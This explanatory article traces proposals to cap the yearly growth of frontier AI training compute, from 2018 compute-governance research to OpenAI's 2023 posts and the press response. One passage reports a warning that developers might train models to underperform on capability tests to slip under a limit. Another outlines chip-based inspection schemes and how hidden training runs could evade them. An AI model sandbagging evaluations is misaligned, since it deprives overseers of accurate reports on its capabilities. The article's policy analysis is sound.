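# Proposals to limit the yearly growth of frontier AI compute: where they came from and how they were received

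## What is a limit on yearly compute growth?

A limit on yearly compute growth is a rule that the computing work used to train the most capable AI systems may grow by no more than a set factor each year. Developers could still build larger systems, but more slowly than their money and chips would allow. The idea became widely known in 2023, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, suggested that leading developers might one day agree to limit the growth of compute. A few months later, it wrote about a yearly limit on the growth of capability instead. Campaigners, legislators and rival companies have since proposed related measures, such as pauses, ceilings and reporting requirements, and people often argue about them all as if they were one proposal. As of December 2026, no government or company has publicly adopted a yearly growth limit.

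### Compute and how people count it

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, distinguishes two senses of "compute": the hardware that developers need to build and run an AI system, and the amount of calculation that goes into training one. Calculation is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on decimal numbers. FLOP/s stands for floating-point operations per second and measures how fast hardware works. The difference matters in law because a treaty could set its limit in either unit, as *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out. A slow cluster of chips that runs for a year can do as much total work as a fast one does in a month.

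Training adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, until the model predicts its training data well. *Estimation*, a methods page from Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, explains two ways to work out how much compute this took. The first counts operations. For each piece of text, running the model takes about two operations per parameter and the correction afterwards takes about four, so the total is roughly 6 × parameters × pieces of text. The second multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the top speed of each chip and the share of that speed the chips actually reached, typically 30 to 50% in large runs.

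Epoch AI estimated the training compute of Llama 2, a well-documented model from Meta, both ways. Counting operations for 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion pieces of text gives 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Using the hardware records, 1.7 million chip-hours at 40% of top speed, gives 7.7 × 10^23. The two estimates are close, but they depend on details that Meta published. Estimates are less accurate when developers publish little. Epoch AI treats its best estimates as accurate to within a factor of 3 and its most speculative ones, including GPT-4, to within a factor of about 30. If a rule let compute double each year, even a threefold error would exceed a year's permitted growth, so regulators would need the developers' own records to enforce it.

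### How fast frontier compute is growing

A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. For its statistics, Epoch AI counts only models that were among the top five by training compute on the day of their release. According to its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, with a plausible range of 4x to 6x a year. The largest training run it lists is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Elon Musk's company xAI released that model in 2025, and at the usual rate of growth, the largest unpublished runs are probably well past that figure by now.

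Developers get this growth by using more chips, running them for longer and buying better ones. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, which found overall growth nearer 4x, estimated that the number of chips rose roughly 1.7x a year, the length of training runs 1.5x and the speed of the hardware 1.4x. Most of the growth therefore comes from decisions to spend more money and time, with only a small part due to chip design.

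They spend it because more compute has tended to bring more capability, with gains regular enough that researchers began to speak of scaling laws. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes the doubts that followed when OpenAI's very large GPT-4.5 disappointed many users in early 2025. More compute doesn't always bring more capability, and better training methods can raise capability without extra compute.

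### Five rules that people confuse

A growth limit can be written as a formula:

C(t) = C0 × g^t

Here C0 is the largest training run the rule allows at the start, t is the number of years since then, and g is the factor by which the limit grows each year. If g is 2, the limit doubles every year. Developers may not exceed the current year's limit, but a run that is too large this year will be allowed in a later year.

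In March 2023 Cleo Nardo published a complete example of such a limit, *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*. An OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten, so 0.2 OOMs a year means growth of 58% a year, or a doubling every 18 months. Nardo started the limit at 10^24 FLOP in 2022, so it would reach 10^25 in 2027 and 10^26 in 2032. Nardo estimated that GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two weeks earlier, would not have been allowed until March 2029. Under the same schedule, a training run the size of Grok 4's would not be legal until 2036.

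The base year matters as much as the growth rate. Nardo deliberately chose one in the past, because starting the count on the day of the negotiation would give anyone who wanted a looser limit a motive to delay the talks. A commenter replied that with a limit already below the frontier, every company without its own GPT-4 would have to accept second-class status until 2029, and that this made adoption much less likely. Nardo also set a single limit for the whole world, a choice that isn't visible in the formula. If each developer instead had its own C0 and the same g, a company that began with a tenth of the leader's allowance would still have a tenth of it twenty years later.

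A fixed ceiling is the same formula with g set to 1. The compute limit for a training run stays the same every year, and anything below it is unrestricted. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* presents a draft treaty of this type, which Andrea Miotti co-wrote. The draft's main provision bans AI development above a stated level of compute. Such a ceiling doesn't directly limit what AI can do, because the compute that a dangerous system requires may fall over time. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as it falls, more actors become able to break an agreement and enforcement gets harder.

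A stepped schedule changes the ceiling at set dates or when set conditions are met, and not by a constant factor. For example, legislators might hold the limit at one level until developers had passed some safety test and then raise it tenfold. Between steps, the schedule works exactly like a fixed ceiling, so it is easy to mistake for one, especially when a proposal gives the first number and leaves the later ones to a future regulator.

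A pause halts training beyond the current frontier for a set time or until some condition is met. Developers may still use their existing models and train smaller ones. A pause does not restrict how fast compute grows after it ends, which is its main difference from a growth limit.

A reporting threshold requires developers who train a model with more than a set amount of compute to notify a regulator or meet other duties, such as testing, but it doesn't cap the compute they may use. The thresholds that governments have written into law are of this kind, and *Beyond Training* (2026) found that all of them are based on training compute and none on inference, the work of running a finished model. A fixed threshold applies these duties to more models as the frontier advances. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) dated the first known model above 10^26 FLOP to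 February 2025 and projected about 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030.

### The same frontier under each rule

If the largest training run today uses 10^26 FLOP and, without a limit, that figure would grow 4x a year, the largest run in three years would use 10^26 × 4^3, or 6.4 × 10^27 FLOP. The rates and dates are illustrative, and the example assumes that everyone complies with the limit and that developers always train the largest model allowed.

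| Rule | Setting | Frontier after three years | Reaches 6.4 × 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 4x growth a year | 6.4 × 10^27 | Year three |
| Growth limit | At most 2x a year | 8 × 10^26 | Year six |
| Fixed ceiling | 10^26 in every year | 10^26 | Not while the ceiling lasts |
| Stepped schedule | 10^26 for two years, then 10^27 if developers pass a safety test | 10^27, or 10^26 if they fail | Depends on later steps |
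| Pause | Six months, then 4x growth again | 3.2 × 10^27, or 6.4 × 10^27 with full catch-up | After three and a half years, or in year three |
| Reporting threshold | Duties above 10^26 | 6.4 × 10^27 | Year three |

Halving the yearly growth factor from 4 to 2 doubles the time the frontier needs to reach any given size, because two doublings make one quadrupling. The delay therefore keeps growing, since one year of growth becomes two, three become six, and ten become twenty. At the 5x a year that Epoch AI measures, a 2x limit would stretch three years of growth into about seven.

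A six-month pause delays the frontier by at most six months, and possibly less, however far ahead one looks. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* contrasts two simple models of what happens when a restriction on training ends. In one, growth resumes at its old rate and the lost time is never made up, which gives the 3.2 × 10^27 in the table. In the other, developers have accumulated chips and better methods in the meantime, and they jump to where they would have been without the restriction. AI Impacts thinks the truth lies somewhere between the two but doesn't claim to know where. The potential that builds up during a restriction is usually called overhang, and it became a standard objection to pausing.

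Growth limits build up an overhang too. In the example, the unrestricted frontier is 8 times larger than the permitted one after three years and 64 times larger after six, so a sudden repeal in year six would allow a much larger jump in compute than the end of a short pause. The Substack writer felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, nevertheless prefers a slowly rising cap. He argues that a short early pause delays progress but leaves the later, more dangerous stretch as brief as before, whereas a lasting limit makes that stretch longer. The argument holds only if the limit is still in force when that stretch begins.

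### A limit on what?

So far, the limit has applied to the largest single training run. This version is the easiest to state, but it leaves much of companies' compute unrestricted. According to felipecalerof, the final run accounts for only about a tenth of the compute that companies use for research and development. The rest includes the experiments in which they find better methods. A cap on the size of one run also doesn't limit the number of runs. The largest data center at the end of 2025 could have trained more than 20 models on the scale of GPT-4 every month, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025).

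A limit could instead apply to the total stock of chips, or to the rate at which factories add to it. This would cover experiments and inference as well as training. It would also affect many firms that build no frontier models, since a lot of the world's AI compute is outside the top laboratories, according to Epoch AI. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements, two of which include caps on chip production. One of those two, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), calls for a "Compute Pause Button" that works by restricting access to hardware.

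The stock of chips and the largest training run grow at different speeds, so a limit that slows one may not affect the other. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026 put the growth of total computing capacity at 2.6x in a year, about half the rate for frontier training runs. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario offered as a recommendation and not a forecast, includes a yearly limit on hardware. A review, *Plan A by AI 2040*, quotes the limit as 4x annual growth in the production of compute and robots. A 4x limit on the largest training run would slightly slow the present trend. The same limit on chip production would have no effect at today's pace, and would matter only if the industry expanded much faster, as it does in the scenario.

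Most advocates of a limit care about capability, which has no agreed unit. A partial answer is effective compute, which is training compute adjusted upward for better algorithms. If a new method halves the FLOP needed for a given result, a run that uses it counts double. Scharre (2024) used effective compute in his projections in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, and Nardo built the same correction into *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*. If a limit let effective compute double each year, and algorithms alone became twice as efficient each year, raw training compute could not grow at all. Someone would also have to measure the improvement in algorithms, which companies increasingly keep secret.

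The other approach is to test the models. Commenters on Nardo's proposal suggested a basket of benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, with a cap on how much the average score could rise in a year, much as economists measure inflation. One of them soon pointed out that developers would turn to new kinds of problem that the basket did not cover. The Epoch Capabilities Index is now a combined score of roughly this sort, and its top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. But the index rises by a number of points rather than by a multiple, as compute does, so there is no obvious way to convert "at most 2x a year" into index points. Epoch AI also revises its methods, most recently in November 2026, so a legal limit in index points would need a rule for what happens after a revision.

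Companies would also have a reason to score badly on this index. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends that the US government learn to measure frontier capability with something like it, but warns that developers might train their models to underperform on the tests. The paper says auditors could probably catch this if they had access to the companies' internal models. A limit on FLOP doesn't require judging whether a model is underperforming on purpose, but it doesn't directly limit what the model can do.

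## Who had proposed governing AI through compute before 2023?

Researchers had been writing about compute as a way to govern AI for about five years before OpenAI suggested limiting the growth of compute. Much of that work drew on OpenAI's *AI and compute* (May 2018), which estimated how much computation had gone into the best-known AI results since 2012. Its authors were Danny Hernandez and Dario Amodei, who now runs the rival company Anthropic.

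### A tenfold increase every year

The estimates ran from AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that set off the current AI boom, to the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero in 2017. The compute used in the largest training runs grew more than 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year. Under Moore's law, by which computing power doubles about every two years, it would have grown sevenfold over the same period.

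Amodei and Hernandez used the same two methods that Epoch AI uses today, and for AlexNet both gave about 5 × 10^17 operations. Training Grok 4 later took roughly a billion times as much. The rise came partly from better chips, but mostly from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and getting the money to pay for them. When Amodei and Hernandez wrote, the hardware for the largest runs cost only a few million dollars, while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on computing hardware, so they thought the trend could last for several more years.

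They asked little of policymakers. They wanted work on safety and malicious use to begin at once, and in a later addendum they suggested more public funding for academic research because some kinds of AI research were becoming expensive. Neither request would have slowed the growth in compute, and the extra funding would probably have added to it.

Within two months of OpenAI's 2018 figures, *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) argued that growth at that rate would become unaffordable. According to *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled less than once more by 2021, whereas OpenAI's trend line would have predicted more than ten doublings. Growth then picked up, and over the decade to 2022 the doubling time was closer to six months. If a government had responded to the 2018 figures by limiting growth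 to 2x a year, the limit would have allowed an eightfold increase by 2021 and would not have constrained any developer.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

A month before the compute analysis, OpenAI had published its Charter, a short statement of the principles it meant to follow. The Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race that left no time for safety precautions. So it committed to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

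This promise is far from a growth limit, since it would take one competitor out of the race and leave the leader free to go at any speed. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether a rival was safe enough and close enough to qualify. Until then, another of the Charter's principles required the company to stay at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because it thought advocacy alone would have too little influence. Still, a leading developer had written that competition might leave too little time for safety, and that it might therefore give up its own attempt. OpenAI referred to the promise again in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, the February 2023 statement in which it raised the idea of limiting compute growth. Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI's newest principles no longer included the promise, although the Charter on the company's website still contained it in June.

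### Why chips seemed easier to govern than software

The Charter doesn't mention compute. The argument for using compute as a point of control rests on four properties of AI chips: they are detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and they come from very few suppliers. Algorithms and trained models do worse on most of these counts, largely because people can copy and share them easily. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues) set out the four properties together in February 2024, but the ideas in it are older.

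*Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Hwang, 2018) argued that hardware is more centralized than software and data, easier to monitor and less able to escape regulation. It came out in March 2018, before OpenAI's analysis, and Sastry and colleagues describe Hwang as among the first to highlight the role of compute in AI governance. Hwang reported that Nvidia held 72.8% of the market for graphics processors, the chips on which most AI training ran, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC had 59% of the market for manufacturing other firms' chip designs. A new factory could cost $20 billion, which kept most newcomers out. Sastry and colleagues add that a single company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

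The argument that compute is easier to measure came from Amodei and Hernandez, who wrote that algorithms and data are difficult to track while compute is "unusually quantifiable". A regulator can count chips and look up how fast each one works, but has no comparable unit for algorithmic ideas.

*Some AI Governance Research Ideas* (Anderljung and Carlier, 2021) set out a research agenda for governing AI through compute. Heim (2021) drew on it in *Transformative AI and Compute* to explain why large amounts of compute are hard to hide. The machines fill buildings the size of football fields and need enormous amounts of electricity, as well as water for cooling. Heim, an electrical engineer, was later a main author on the 2024 paper.

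Excludability means that a seller or a government can keep chips from a particular buyer. The term comes from Sastry and colleagues, but governments had acted on the idea long before. Hwang described American export rules that required the Commerce Department to review sales of computers above a set performance level to certain countries. In 2021 researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, applied the idea to AI. As Anderljung and Carlier summarize their case, China could not make the most advanced chips itself, and the United States and its allies should preserve this bottleneck and use it to monitor or restrict what others did with the chips. Anderljung and Carlier agreed that the bottleneck was worth having but thought it should be used sparingly at first, because heavy restrictions would push China to build its own chip industry.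 But in October 2022 the American government blocked sales of high-performance chips to China.

Hwang had warned that hardware might become less useful for governing AI. New methods could let developers train good models with less computation, and worries about access to chips would give them a reason to look for these methods. Anderljung and Carlier worried that a developer cut off by one cloud provider could switch to another. When Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler in 2021, Parler was back online with another provider within about a month. A developer with more money and skill could presumably move faster, so Anderljung and Carlier expected that rules would need to cover many countries.

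### Measuring, monitoring and restricting

Most of the early proposals were about information. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) wanted outsiders to be able to check AI developers' claims about their work. Compute records could help. If an auditor found that a company had far more computing power than it had reported using on a project, the difference might point to undisclosed work.

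Developers had no standard way to report compute. Chips had begun to do arithmetic at several levels of precision, and an 8-bit operation needs different hardware from a 64-bit one, so a plain count of operations can mislead. Brundage and colleagues asked one or more laboratories to try accounting for a single project in great detail. They did not want to require comprehensive reporting from everyone, because it would be costly and they weren't sure how well it would work. They also recommended better security features in AI chips and public funding for academic compute, so that university researchers could test companies' claims. A compute limit would need a standard way to report compute, or companies could argue every year about whether they had exceeded it.

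In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark proposed that governments track AI progress, including through compute. Clark had helped with OpenAI's 2018 analysis and was by then at Anthropic. They argued that AI kept surprising officials because governments had no permanent means of measuring it. Language models trained with more compute tended to have more potential for both benefit and harm, so governments could learn early who was likely to build highly capable systems by watching where large amounts of compute were in use. The monitoring they proposed was limited. It relied mainly on published research and on tests of products already on sale, and they said they did not want governments to get privileged access to companies' internal secrets. *The Closing Window* (2026) called for much more monitoring, including mandatory reports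 on AI capabilities and on stockpiles of hardware.

In 2021, Heim's conversations with people who worked on AI governance led him to think that they nearly agreed on the goal of restricting less cautious developers' access to compute. He found no agreement on the policies that would achieve it. Such a restriction would depend on how much each developer was trusted. It could stop a reckless company altogether while a careful one increased its compute tenfold a year, whereas the limit that OpenAI mentioned in 2023 would have applied to the leading developers themselves.

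### How inspectors could check a training run

None of this would work between rivals unless each could check on the other. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), whose title refers to a DeepMind language model, gave the first detailed technical design for such checks, but it appeared in March 2023, slightly after the period covered here. Shavit wanted inspectors to be able to detect forbidden training runs, even by a government with skilled hackers, without making honest developers hand over their models or data.

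In this design, software built into the chip occasionally saves a copy of the part of the model in the chip's memory, and this copy serves as a fingerprint of the training. The developer keeps a record of each run, including its data, its settings and several intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors then examine a random sample of chips. For every fingerprint they find, the developer has to produce a matching record, and the two sides check securely that repeating the recorded training would lead to the same fingerprint. The countries that produce chips also track where each one goes, so that nobody can train a model on chips the inspectors don't know about.

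If a hidden run used one chip in every hundred, and each of those chips kept a fingerprint, inspectors who examined 300 randomly chosen chips would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

The system could verify compliance with several kinds of rule, including rules about training data or test scores. It could also verify the total compute used in a run. To enforce a yearly growth limit, inspectors would only have to compare that total with the year's allowance. Shavit mentioned reporting duties, bans, approval requirements and compulsory safety measures, but no yearly schedule.

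Shavit acknowledged gaps in his proposal. Companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features, and governments might not be able to find them. Anyone who owned enough of these chips could secretly carry out training runs up to a certain size. If someone trained a forbidden model, copies could spread undetected and run on ordinary consumer hardware. Parts of the design also depended on unsolved technical problems. Nuclear inspections made him optimistic. The same centrifuges can produce reactor fuel or material for bombs, yet inspectors have helped keep the number of nuclear-armed countries to nine while 33 have benefited from nuclear power.

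### Could anyone slow AI down?

There was a separate debate about whether slowing AI was worth discussing. In a December 2022 essay, *Let's think about slowing down AI*, AI Impacts co-founder Katja Grace argued that people who feared human extinction from AI had dismissed the idea too quickly. She found it odd that so many of them were working on ambitious plans to build a safe superhuman system, while so few were working on the more ordinary plan of not building a dangerous one, or at least delaying it.

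Grace's main evidence was that societies often hold back valuable technologies. Her examples included nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about half a million people a year worldwide. In the 1970s the first scientists to splice genes between organisms organized a moratorium on their own work, then agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California. Grace was especially interested in human genetic modification, which countries have mostly avoided without a worldwide treaty, even though it might give them an advantage over others. When a scientist in China edited the genes of babies, the authorities there imprisoned him.

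These cases are good evidence that a profitable technology can sometimes be stopped, but weaker evidence for a growth limit. In most of them, regulators refused permission, the public objected, or scientists held back. None involved competitors who kept building but agreed to limit their yearly growth.

Grace also responded to the objection that AI is an arms race, in which anyone who slows down loses. She built a simple model with two developers who each divide their effort between safety and capability. More work on capability raises a developer's chance of finishing first, while each gets some benefit from the other's safety work. A developer gains little from winning if its own system then destroys everyone. Either speeding up or slowing down could be the better choice, depending on which plausible numbers she put in.

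Grace argued that much could be done to slow AI without a world government, which some critics had said would be necessary. Researchers might decline to do work they had come to see as dangerous, and companies or countries might act for their own reasons. Others doubted that regulators understood AI well enough to regulate it sensibly. Grace answered that clumsy rules may be enough if the aim is delay. That answer gives little support to a limit on compute growth, which depends on careful measurement. She also thought a few extra years could be valuable because they would leave more time for safety research and for politics to change.

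### Had anyone proposed a number?

No publication from before 2023 is known to have proposed a numerical limit on the yearly growth of AI compute. The export rules that Hwang described contained numbers, but these applied to the performance of computers sold to certain countries and did not affect domestic growth. Grace's list of ways to slow AI included reducing the supply of compute, for example through rules on production and trade, but specified no rate or ceiling. Even in 2024, Sastry and colleagues offered "changing the overall pace of AI progress" only as an illustration of a possible use of compute policy, and they noted that they disagreed about which of their options were desirable.

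Nardo's target of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, published at the end of March 2023, appears to be the earliest public proposal with a specific figure. OpenAI had raised the idea about a month earlier without giving one. Someone may well have suggested a figure before then in a private memo or a forum comment. The field was small, and some of its work never became public. Anderljung and Carlier, for example, credit unpublished research by Denise Melchin and Shahar Avin for one of the policy routes they discuss.

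## What did OpenAI propose in 2023?

OpenAI suggested limiting the growth of compute in a February 2023 blog post and the growth of capability in another that May. Together, the suggestions take up less than two sentences, and neither post includes a plan for implementing a limit. But they came from a leading developer, and the March pause letter quoted the first about a month after it appeared.

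### One sentence about compute

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, drafted *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which mostly defends releasing AI systems one after another. OpenAI argued that a gradual transition to AGI was better than a sudden one, because people and institutions could learn from weaker systems and write rules while the stakes were still low. The company said it would significantly change its release plans if the balance between benefits and harms shifted.

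OpenAI suggested that the most advanced AI projects might at some point need to "limit the rate of growth of compute used for creating new models". The suggestion came in a paragraph about outside checks. OpenAI also said there that developers like itself should submit to independent audits before releasing a system, and might at some point need independent review before training one. It called for public standards on when to stop a training run, and for major governments to have some insight into runs above a certain size.

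This sentence describes an agreement among a few leading developers, with no role for governments. It does not make clear which compute the limit would cover. Read literally, "compute used for creating new models" includes compute for the many experiments that come before a large training run, but not compute for running finished models for customers. OpenAI may have meant only the large runs.

OpenAI came closest to giving a reason for the compute limit in a later passage. It expected that an AI able to speed up its own development could bring very fast change, especially in the last stages. It thought a slower transition would be easier to make safe, so leading projects would probably have to coordinate to slow down "at critical junctures". Even if researchers had solved the technical problems by then, society might need the extra time to adapt. OpenAI didn't tie this passage to the limit,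 though slower compute growth would be an obvious way to slow the transition.

### Promises about later

In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2023) compared OpenAI's statement to an imaginary one from ExxonMobil about climate change. The ExxonMobil statement is excellent. The company has consulted the leading environmentalists and promises to do everything they want once climate change becomes a real threat. An environmentalist might be pleased at first, then wonder whether there is any single moment when that happens, whether it is still to come, and whether the company will keep pumping oil until then.

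OpenAI's stated reason for continuing its work was that society adapts better when it meets AI in small steps. Alexander thought this was a reason to move much more slowly than OpenAI was. A company that believed this would release one system, then wait until people had adjusted and safety researchers had learned what they could before releasing the next. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February and was about to announce GPT-4. Over the previous year, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had moved their date for superintelligence from about 2043 to 2031, which left safety researchers eight years instead of twenty. Alexander suspected that the forecasters had overreacted, but he still thought OpenAI's work had reduced the time available.

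Alexander also tried to reconstruct the longer arguments that people at OpenAI might have in mind. According to one, if researchers find most of the good algorithms early, later progress will depend on buying more computers, which is slow and hard to hide. If they hold back now, a future AI might discover the missing algorithms itself and improve very quickly on hardware it already has. A company that accepted this argument could race today and still favor a compute limit later, when the limit would work best. Alexander was skeptical. He wrote that earlier attempts to build a lead had mostly sped up everyone else, and that the plan depends on companies that race now becoming careful just when their products are most valuable.

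Still, he welcomed the statement because OpenAI had offered to "destroy the world a bit less". He guessed that the paragraph on audits and compute referred to ARC Evals, a new project to test AI systems for dangerous abilities. He advised OpenAI to make its promises firmer. Unlike the sentence on compute, the Charter's promise to assist a rival gave a typical triggering condition, and he wanted OpenAI to say who would decide when it applied. He compared this to ExxonMobil legally binding itself to change course when warming passed 1.5 degrees.

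Before publishing, Altman sent a draft for criticism to people including Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects advanced AI to kill everyone unless its makers change course. Soares (2023) later published his notes alongside the draft and the final text in *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*. Altman left the passage on slowing down at critical junctures unchanged, although Soares had told him that it sounded nice in principle but that the only plan he had heard was to keep releasing systems and hope to learn something.

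Another note seems to have had more effect. Soares had written that capabilities were far ahead of safety research, and that if progress stopped that day, safety researchers would have years of catching up to do. In the published version, OpenAI added a sentence saying it was important for the ratio of safety progress to capability progress to increase. A growth limit would be one way to raise that ratio. Still, Soares thought that Altman had mostly reworded the draft to accommodate more views without engaging much with the arguments, and he doubted that OpenAI would live up to what he called its "admirable phrases".

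### A yearly limit on capability

The second post, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), appeared on 22 May, after the release of GPT-4 and six days after Altman's testimony to the Senate. Altman wrote it with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. They used "superintelligence" to mean systems far more capable than even AGI. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations.

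OpenAI proposed three ideas: coordination among the leading developers, an international agency, and research on how to make a superintelligence safe. It said there were many ways to coordinate and gave two examples, the second of which was a growth limit. Major governments could set up a joint project that included many of the existing efforts, or "we could collectively agree" to limit the growth of "AI capability at the frontier" to "a certain rate per year", with a new organization to back the agreement.

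In a joint project, the pace would be an internal decision, so nobody would have to negotiate a growth rate with a rival. Under a growth limit, the companies would stay separate and keep competing, but the most advanced of them could not advance faster than the agreed rate.

The limit, which had been half a sentence about the future in February, was now one of two examples under the first main idea. It would now apply per year and have an enforcer of some kind. It is less clear than in February who would agree to the limit, because "we" could mean the leading developers, their governments or everyone.

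The largest change was that the May version limited capability instead of compute, and OpenAI gave no reason for the change. A limit on capability tracks the danger more closely because it also covers progress from better algorithms. If each version allowed a doubling every year, and better algorithms tripled what developers could get from the same compute over a year, the February version would still let effective compute grow sixfold. If the May version counted effective compute, developers would have to cut the compute they actually used by a third. The May version is therefore potentially far stricter, but harder to enforce without an agreed unit of capability.

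Neither version specifies the rate, the unit, the starting date, the event that would bring the limit into force or the penalty for exceeding it. Nardo's yearly target, published between the two posts, included the first three. It's also unclear whether the limit would apply to each company separately or only to the most advanced model in the world. The phrase "at the frontier" suggests the latter, which would let a company that was behind catch up as fast as it liked.

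The May post ends by thanking six people, including Miles Brundage and Helen Toner. Brundage had led the 2020 report that asked laboratories to try accounting for their compute. Toner was a member of OpenAI's board and also worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. What they contributed to the passage on growth isn't public.

### An agency to back the limit

The organization OpenAI had in mind would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects civilian nuclear sites. It would have authority over any project above a certain threshold, set in capability or in resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, restrict how widely they released models, and set security requirements. OpenAI ended this list with "etc." and did not mention a power to limit growth, although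 its previous paragraph had relied on such an organization to back the limit.

The plan still included compute, but as something to measure. OpenAI thought that tracking compute and energy use "could go a long way" and gave some hope that such an agency might be possible. This tracking would be enough to check compliance with the limit OpenAI had suggested in February, but not with the one it was now suggesting.

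OpenAI suggested that companies could begin by voluntarily adopting some of the rules that the agency might one day impose, and that individual countries could then do the same. It made no similar suggestion for the growth limit. It also did not offer to slow its own work, or to approach other companies about a shared growth rate while governments decided.

The IAEA has its own weaknesses. Quartz's *OpenAI sees the IAEA as the future model* noted that North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors and left the agency in 1994. It also noted that in 2019 the IAEA's director general said budget cuts and the spread of nuclear technology were making it hard to keep up with inspections. TechCrunch thought an AI agency built the same way might be unable to switch off a bad actor's system but could at least set standards and track whether countries kept to them.

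OpenAI's proposed rules would have exempted most AI developers. Companies and open-source projects would have been free to build models below "a significant capability threshold" without licenses or audits. OpenAI compared the risks of existing systems to those of other internet technologies, so GPT-4, then the most capable model on the market, was presumably below the threshold. It is therefore unclear when the growth limit would have started. A limit on all frontier models could have started immediately, but one that covered only the models the agency would supervise would have had nothing to restrict in May 2023.

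The post closes by arguing against trying to stop superintelligence. OpenAI wrote that the benefits were too attractive, the cost of building it was falling every year, and the number of groups working on it was rising quickly. It added that stopping it would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might fail. Several of these points also count against a growth limit, because an agreement would have to last for years and cover more groups as costs fall and others join in.

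In the comments on *[Linkpost] Governance of superintelligence by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader was confused about how this passage fitted with the agency and the call for coordination. Another replied that OpenAI must have meant stopping forever, which would still leave room to slow down or even pause. The February post supports that reading, because OpenAI wrote there that society could not and should not stop AGI "forever". An agreement to slow down might be easier to keep than a ban, since the companies that signed it could keep improving and selling their models.

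### The press reported the agency

Most news coverage described the agency and left out the growth limit. The Washington Examiner's *ChatGPT developer calls for international regulatory agency for powerful AI* (2023), published the same evening, covered the agency and the tracking of compute. Moon's *How three tech insiders view AI regulation* (2023) described the agency and compared OpenAI's view with that of Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. Schmidt wanted the main companies to agree among themselves to avoid a "race to the bottom", because he thought nobody outside the industry understood the technology well enough to regulate it.

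Prakash (2023), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google's Sundar Pichai are now begging governments*, wrote that Altman had offered two options, a joint government project or a body like the IAEA. The two options in OpenAI's post were the joint project and the growth limit, and the agency was a separate idea that might support the limit. Prakash's article did not mention that OpenAI had suggested slowing anything down. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* reported both options correctly.

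TechCrunch didn't mention a yearly rate either. It reported that OpenAI's leaders supported "tapping the brakes" but had no plans to do so yet, and it called the post "light on details and commitments".

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long weekly newsletter on AI, reprinted the whole post, but his summary in *AI #13* (Mowshowitz, 2023) left out the limit on yearly compute growth. It listed an agency, controls on new frontier models and freedom for smaller ones. He thought the post was about as good as anyone could expect from a document of this kind, apart from its lack of detail and its failure to admit how hard the technical problems were. He also complained that nobody was working on the actual legal text.

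Mowshowitz quoted a warning from Brian Chau, another writer on AI, that vague proposals would backfire. Chau expected American officials to subsidize AI development while restricting ordinary people's access to it, which would lose the economic benefits and do nothing to stop AGI. Mowshowitz agreed that details mattered but replied that Altman had clearly proposed restricting the training of large new models while leaving new uses of small ones alone. That is a fair description of the proposed agency, but the growth limit had no such details.

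### Did OpenAI mean it?

Alberto Romero, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, was one of the few who discussed the limit itself. In *Superintelligence*, Romero (2023) found it interesting, provided that smaller and open-source projects stayed unrestricted. But he expected that any plan requiring everyone's cooperation would fail, because many people didn't believe that superintelligence was a threat or even a possibility. He also wondered how much OpenAI believed in slowing down, given that it had rejected the six-month pause.

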